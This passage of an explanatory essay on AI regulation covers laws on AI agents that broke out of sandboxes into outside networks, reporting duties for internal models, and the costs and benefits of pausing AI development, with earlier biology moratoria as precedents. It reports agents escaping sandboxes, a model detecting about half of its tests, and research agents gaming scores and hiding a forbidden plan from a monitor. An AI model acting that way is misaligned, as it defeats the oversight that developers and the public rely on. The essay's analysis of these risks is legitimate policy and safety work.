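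Older laws on cyberattacks wouldn't have filled the gap. They usually require the victim to report, since nobody expects intruders to report themselves. Unlike most intruders, an AI developer whose agent breaks in by accident keeps detailed logs and may be willing to disclose the break-in. The law could therefore require the developer to notify the victim directly, perhaps within 72 hours of discovery, whether or not the model was on sale.

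None of the laws would clearly have prevented the break-ins. California's came closest, because it requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. But it sets no minimum standard for a sandbox. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require certain tests to run on networks physically cut off from the internet. Such a rule would have stopped most of these agents, but it would not suit an agent that has to do research online, like the one in the Medicare portal.

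A duty to report near misses might have helped too. Airline pilots already report close calls as well as crashes. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet. A report within 15 days would have reached a regulator by about mid-June, some four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the regulator would still have had to understand the report better than OpenAI's staff understood the warning signs.

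### Rules for models that nobody has released

The models that most speed up AI research may be internal ones, which most duties in force don't cover. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, and attributes much of the speed-up in Anthropic's development to models like these. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either cover such internal use poorly or don't say what companies have to measure. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, complained in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026 that evidence about automated research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

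Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms improve, how they supervise the AI systems that do research, and any incidents involving internal models. Cunningham and colleagues would also have each company report how it divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and running those AI systems. Governments could also require an outside evaluation before a company uses a new model internally.

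Rules for releasing a model are easier to write than rules for using it inside the company, because a release happens on a known date. Internal use begins gradually, when one team tries a half-trained model on a small job. A law that required approval for every trial would stop ordinary research. Legislators could instead require approval only when a company gives a model certain permissions, such as changing the code that trains its successor or starting large experiments by itself. Companies already have to grant these permissions, so inspectors could look for a record of the decision.

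### Ways to make the rules faster

A legislature can leave the details to an agency. Amodei would model such an agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which keeps unsafe aircraft out of the air without asking Congress about each one. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the Parliament and national governments then have three months to object and can extend that to six. This is much faster than passing a new law, but still long enough for companies to release one or two new generations of models. An American agency would need clear authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

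Automatic reviews, such as the yearly one in SB 53, are worth having, but nothing changes unless the legislature acts on them. A law that expires unless legislators renew it puts more pressure on them, but they may miss the date. In September 2025, for example, Congress let a law expire that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks, and did not restore it until November. A safer design for frontier AI would make a requirement stricter on a fixed date unless legislators voted to stop it, so that gridlock would not remove a protection.

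Emergency powers are the fastest option. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority used an older, general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service and restored it about four weeks later with changes. The order could work because OpenAI controlled the service, but no similar order could recall an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed power to favour one company by slowing all the others. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. Making each order lapse after 30 days unless a court confirms it would limit abuse further.

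The most promising remedy is to write the stricter rule now and have it take effect when a measured capability appears. Legislators would not have to guess the date, and companies would know in advance what to prepare. But someone would have to measure the capability, and the result might be too uncertain to show whether the rule applies. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. METR's benchmark result for Anthropic has a central estimate of 1.9, which would not trigger the rule, but the range extends to 2.8, which would. Legislators would therefore have to specify in the law who bears the uncertainty, and one who worries about runaway acceleration would choose the upper end.

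METR needed the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff for the assessment, so regulators could repeat it every quarter at each large developer. They would need a legal right to the kind of evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version. They should also expect companies to choose tests that make them look good, and models to detect when they are being tested.

### When fast rules are wrong

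Amodei gives a good reason not to rush into regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He supported transparency rules then, and asked for binding tests only after the dangers were clearer.

Colorado's AI law shows what can happen otherwise. The governor signed it in May 2024, about five weeks after legislators introduced it, and asked the legislature to fix it even as he signed. The law required companies that used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Businesses complained that they could not tell what it required, and in 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. Colorado had time to reconsider because the law had not yet taken effect, but a rule for frontier AI with a similar grace period could be obsolete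 by the time it took effect.

But SB 53 contained a similar mistake, even though Governor Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its definition of loss of control did not cover most of the incidents of the following summer. Forecasts inside the field were no better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

Legislators can therefore rush some rules more safely than others. If a duty to report break-ins is too broad, companies will file some unnecessary reports and officials will have to read them. A badly chosen capability limit could keep a useful model off the market for months or let a dangerous one through, so capability limits deserve the slower process.

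## What would extra time buy, and what would it cost?

People who want to slow AI down have to say what they would do with the time. Amodei thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Models then could not deceive or cheat in any significant way. In September 2026, he said that studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

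The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the co-founder's four uses for extra time: companies would run their operations more carefully, align models better with human values, work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and test models for longer. But the benefits of more advanced AI would arrive later, including medicines that some people would not live to receive.

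### What researchers would work on

The quickest benefit of extra time would be better operations. Anthropic says proper isolation would have prevented all four of its break-ins, and engineers can fix a misconfigured network in days. The company has also used its six-week delay to repair thousands of security problems. The staff it is moving to safety work include leaders of its capabilities research, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so the move speeds up safety work while slowing capabilities research.

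People disagree about whether good operations are enough to make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can succeed if safety mostly takes competence and people who care about it, but that the outlook is grim if it takes much more. He complains that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that careful builders can make the risks very small.

Testing needs more time than the companies have allowed so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on one assessment, nearly twice the length of the company's delay. More weeks would not help much, though, if a model like Astra detects about half of its tests. Interpretability might help with this by letting researchers see from a model's internal activity when it had detected a test, so they would know not to trust its good behaviour there. Nobody can say how many years it would take to develop that ability.

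### An experiment in automated alignment research

The best evidence that current models can help with alignment comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests hidden in a trick prompt.

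Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

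Three to five public tests measured each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across three tests, so a method that improved two results but left the third unchanged scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

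On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

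The researchers also caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents in 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, but some agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined model might.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, which inflates the result. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models can do this work, and it employs one of the authors.

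The experiment answers Amodei's 2023 question for failures that people can already measure. It also weakens the case for a long delay to address those failures, since a problem that agents can reduce in 60 hours does not need a year of extra work. Extra time would be more useful for finding failures that nobody has a test for, which still depends on people.

### Problems that only stronger models may reveal

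*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which handing alignment research to AI could fail. A scheming model could sabotage the work. The research could fail to find a solution, though people would at least know it had failed. Or it could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI notice, so that developers train the next model in the false belief that it is safe. This third failure is possible even if every model is honest. It is most likely on vague questions that no test can score, such as whether a safety argument is sound.

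Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such questions. They add that some failures are too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on that second group would take days instead of half an hour, so alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if both used the same agents.

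In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to make only moderate progress until the dangerous system exists, because researchers can't examine it before then. Once they have the system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old rate, and very slow progress after that. So he would often move quickly until the system is ready, then pause for months or a few years before wide use.

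Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, The Straits Times reported. But Bostrom's timing assumes that a company can hold a dangerous model securely while studying it, and in 2026 the break-ins came from models that companies were testing or using internally. Even someone who accepts his reasoning should therefore want to spend time on better sandboxes before the system exists, since that work does not require a stronger model. A ban on training would have a different weakness on his view, because while it lasted, researchers could not reach the period of very rapid progress that begins once the system exists.

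He may be too optimistic about how much researchers would learn once the system is in the laboratory, because it might be able to recognise tests and hide its reasoning. His rates of safety progress are assumptions, and nobody yet has a superintelligent system to check them against.

### Who would pay for a delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI cures diseases, delaying it means other people will die shortly before a cure. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 7 million would die during a six-week delay. AI would not prevent all of those deaths, and companies could keep selling existing models during a slowdown. Clinical trials would also take years after an AI discovered a drug, but if they took the same time regardless, a discovery made a year later would still reach patients a year later.

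A delay would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom notes that old and sick people are less likely to survive it, and that people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain from the risk of going ahead. A healthy young person in a rich country has less reason to hurry. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he thinks they still have fewer years left than people in rich ones. They would benefit from an early cure only if they could get it, which depends on prices and health services as well as on AI.

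Moving too fast could also harm people who did not want to run the risk, since an AI catastrophe would not be limited to the countries that built the model. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity. If such people controlled the technology, better safety methods might only encourage them to launch sooner.

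### A break-even calculation

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would result in that many preventable deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9%.

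Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death; one-year delay | 0.76 points |
| The delay lasts six weeks | 0.09 points |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| The chance of extinction is already 50% | 0.38 points |
| Preventing a death adds 12 years of life, while extinction takes 40 from the average person | 0.23 points |
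| Ten times as many future people as are alive today also count | 0.07 points |
| The disaster would kill one person in ten | 7.6 points |
| AI prevents no deaths but makes everyone's remaining 40 years twice as good | 1.25 points |

A high existing risk makes waiting less harmful, because many of the people whom early AI saved from disease would die in the disaster anyway. Counting future people has a much larger effect, since extinction would prevent all their lives while a short delay would prevent almost none. In the last row, everybody loses one year's improvement for a year's delay, out of lives worth 80 ordinary years, which is a loss of 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25%. Someone who expects AI to make life much better for the living should therefore want more safety in return for each year of waiting.

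The calculation also assumes that everyone waits. If a rival continued, AI would arrive without the deaths that a delay would cause, but also without the gain in safety, and whoever waited would have lost the lead.

How long to wait depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, and the wait is longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Suppose the chance of extinction starts at 20% and each year's work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 2 points, the second by 1.8, and waiting stops being worthwhile after ten years. If each year removed only a hundredth, the first year would lower the risk by 0.2 points, which is too little to justify waiting. If each year removed half, waiting would stop being worthwhile after four years.

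Bostrom's more detailed models show the same pattern. They also include a simple safety test that can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. With such a test, the best plan has no fixed launch date, because developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works only if developers act on the results, but OpenAI released Astra after its testers could not say whether it was safe.

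### Longer lives and higher incomes

Bostrom's simplest model produces a startling number. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend that to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

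The 97% figure comes from treating a small chance of a very long life as equal to the certainty of an ordinary one. As Bostrom points out, few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, and his later models allow for that reluctance. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who want a slowdown would launch later.

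Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper warns that other important factors would affect the best date, and in a 2003 paper he showed that very long delays can be justified if future people count. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the new paper as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent. He is 58, older than most of the people a delay would affect, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

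In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones starts from income instead of lifespan. He imagines a planner who can run an AI that raises consumption by g a year but carries a yearly chance δ of ending humanity. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The AI then stops, and people keep the income they have reached.

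Another year of AI is worth having as long as the extra income matters more than the added danger. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets in a year from consumption c, and u′(c) is the gain from a little more consumption, the planner should stop when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the right side is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

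How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much.

| γ | Years the AI runs | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
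| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk to get it. If the yearly danger were 2% instead of 1%, the right side would be 5, and the planner would never switch the AI on.

The argument for hurrying is much stronger if AI will cure ageing than if it will mainly make people richer. Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because the value of extra years of healthy life diminishes more slowly than the value of extra goods. Someone who values each year equally would accept up to a 50% risk of death to double their remaining life.

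Jones's basic model keeps the yearly danger constant, so it cannot show how much safety research would benefit from a delay. Bostrom includes safety progress but has to assume its speed. The break-even point is easier to estimate than the effect of a year's research. The main evidence on that effect comes from what scientists did during earlier pauses.

### What two earlier moratoria did with their time

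In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists doing open research complied. It could not stop secret work, and the Soviet weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering at about the same time.

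Scientists used the next seven months to prepare for a conference at Asilomar, in California, where about 140 of them met in February 1975. They sorted experiments by danger and matched each class with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. They also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The conference ended the moratorium for most experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits.

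The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers with NIH money had to follow them, and companies mostly did so voluntarily. Within a few years the NIH relaxed the guidelines, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria in 1982, so the moratorium probably delayed treatments by months rather than years.

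Asilomar is encouraging for people who want a pause with a specific purpose. But the biologists could name the experiments that worried them, few laboratories could do those experiments, and the biologists had no product to launch. An AI company that stops training gives up revenue, and its researchers cannot yet match each dangerous ability with a precaution known to work.

The second pause lasted longer than the first and achieved less. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Officials asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, though the NIH later let roughly half resume. It did not apply to laboratories in other countries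 or to privately funded ones.

The government used the time to get advice. A federal advisory board held meetings, a consulting firm produced an assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and the board made its recommendations in May 2016. The pause ended in December 2017, 38 months after it began, when the health department adopted a new review process. Under that process, experts would weigh the risks and benefits of work likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus before the department funded it.

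The process covered only research the department funded, and in its first five years it reviewed a handful of projects. In 2023 the advisory board said the definition of dangerous research was too narrow. Two years later Trump stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and ordered officials to write a new policy.
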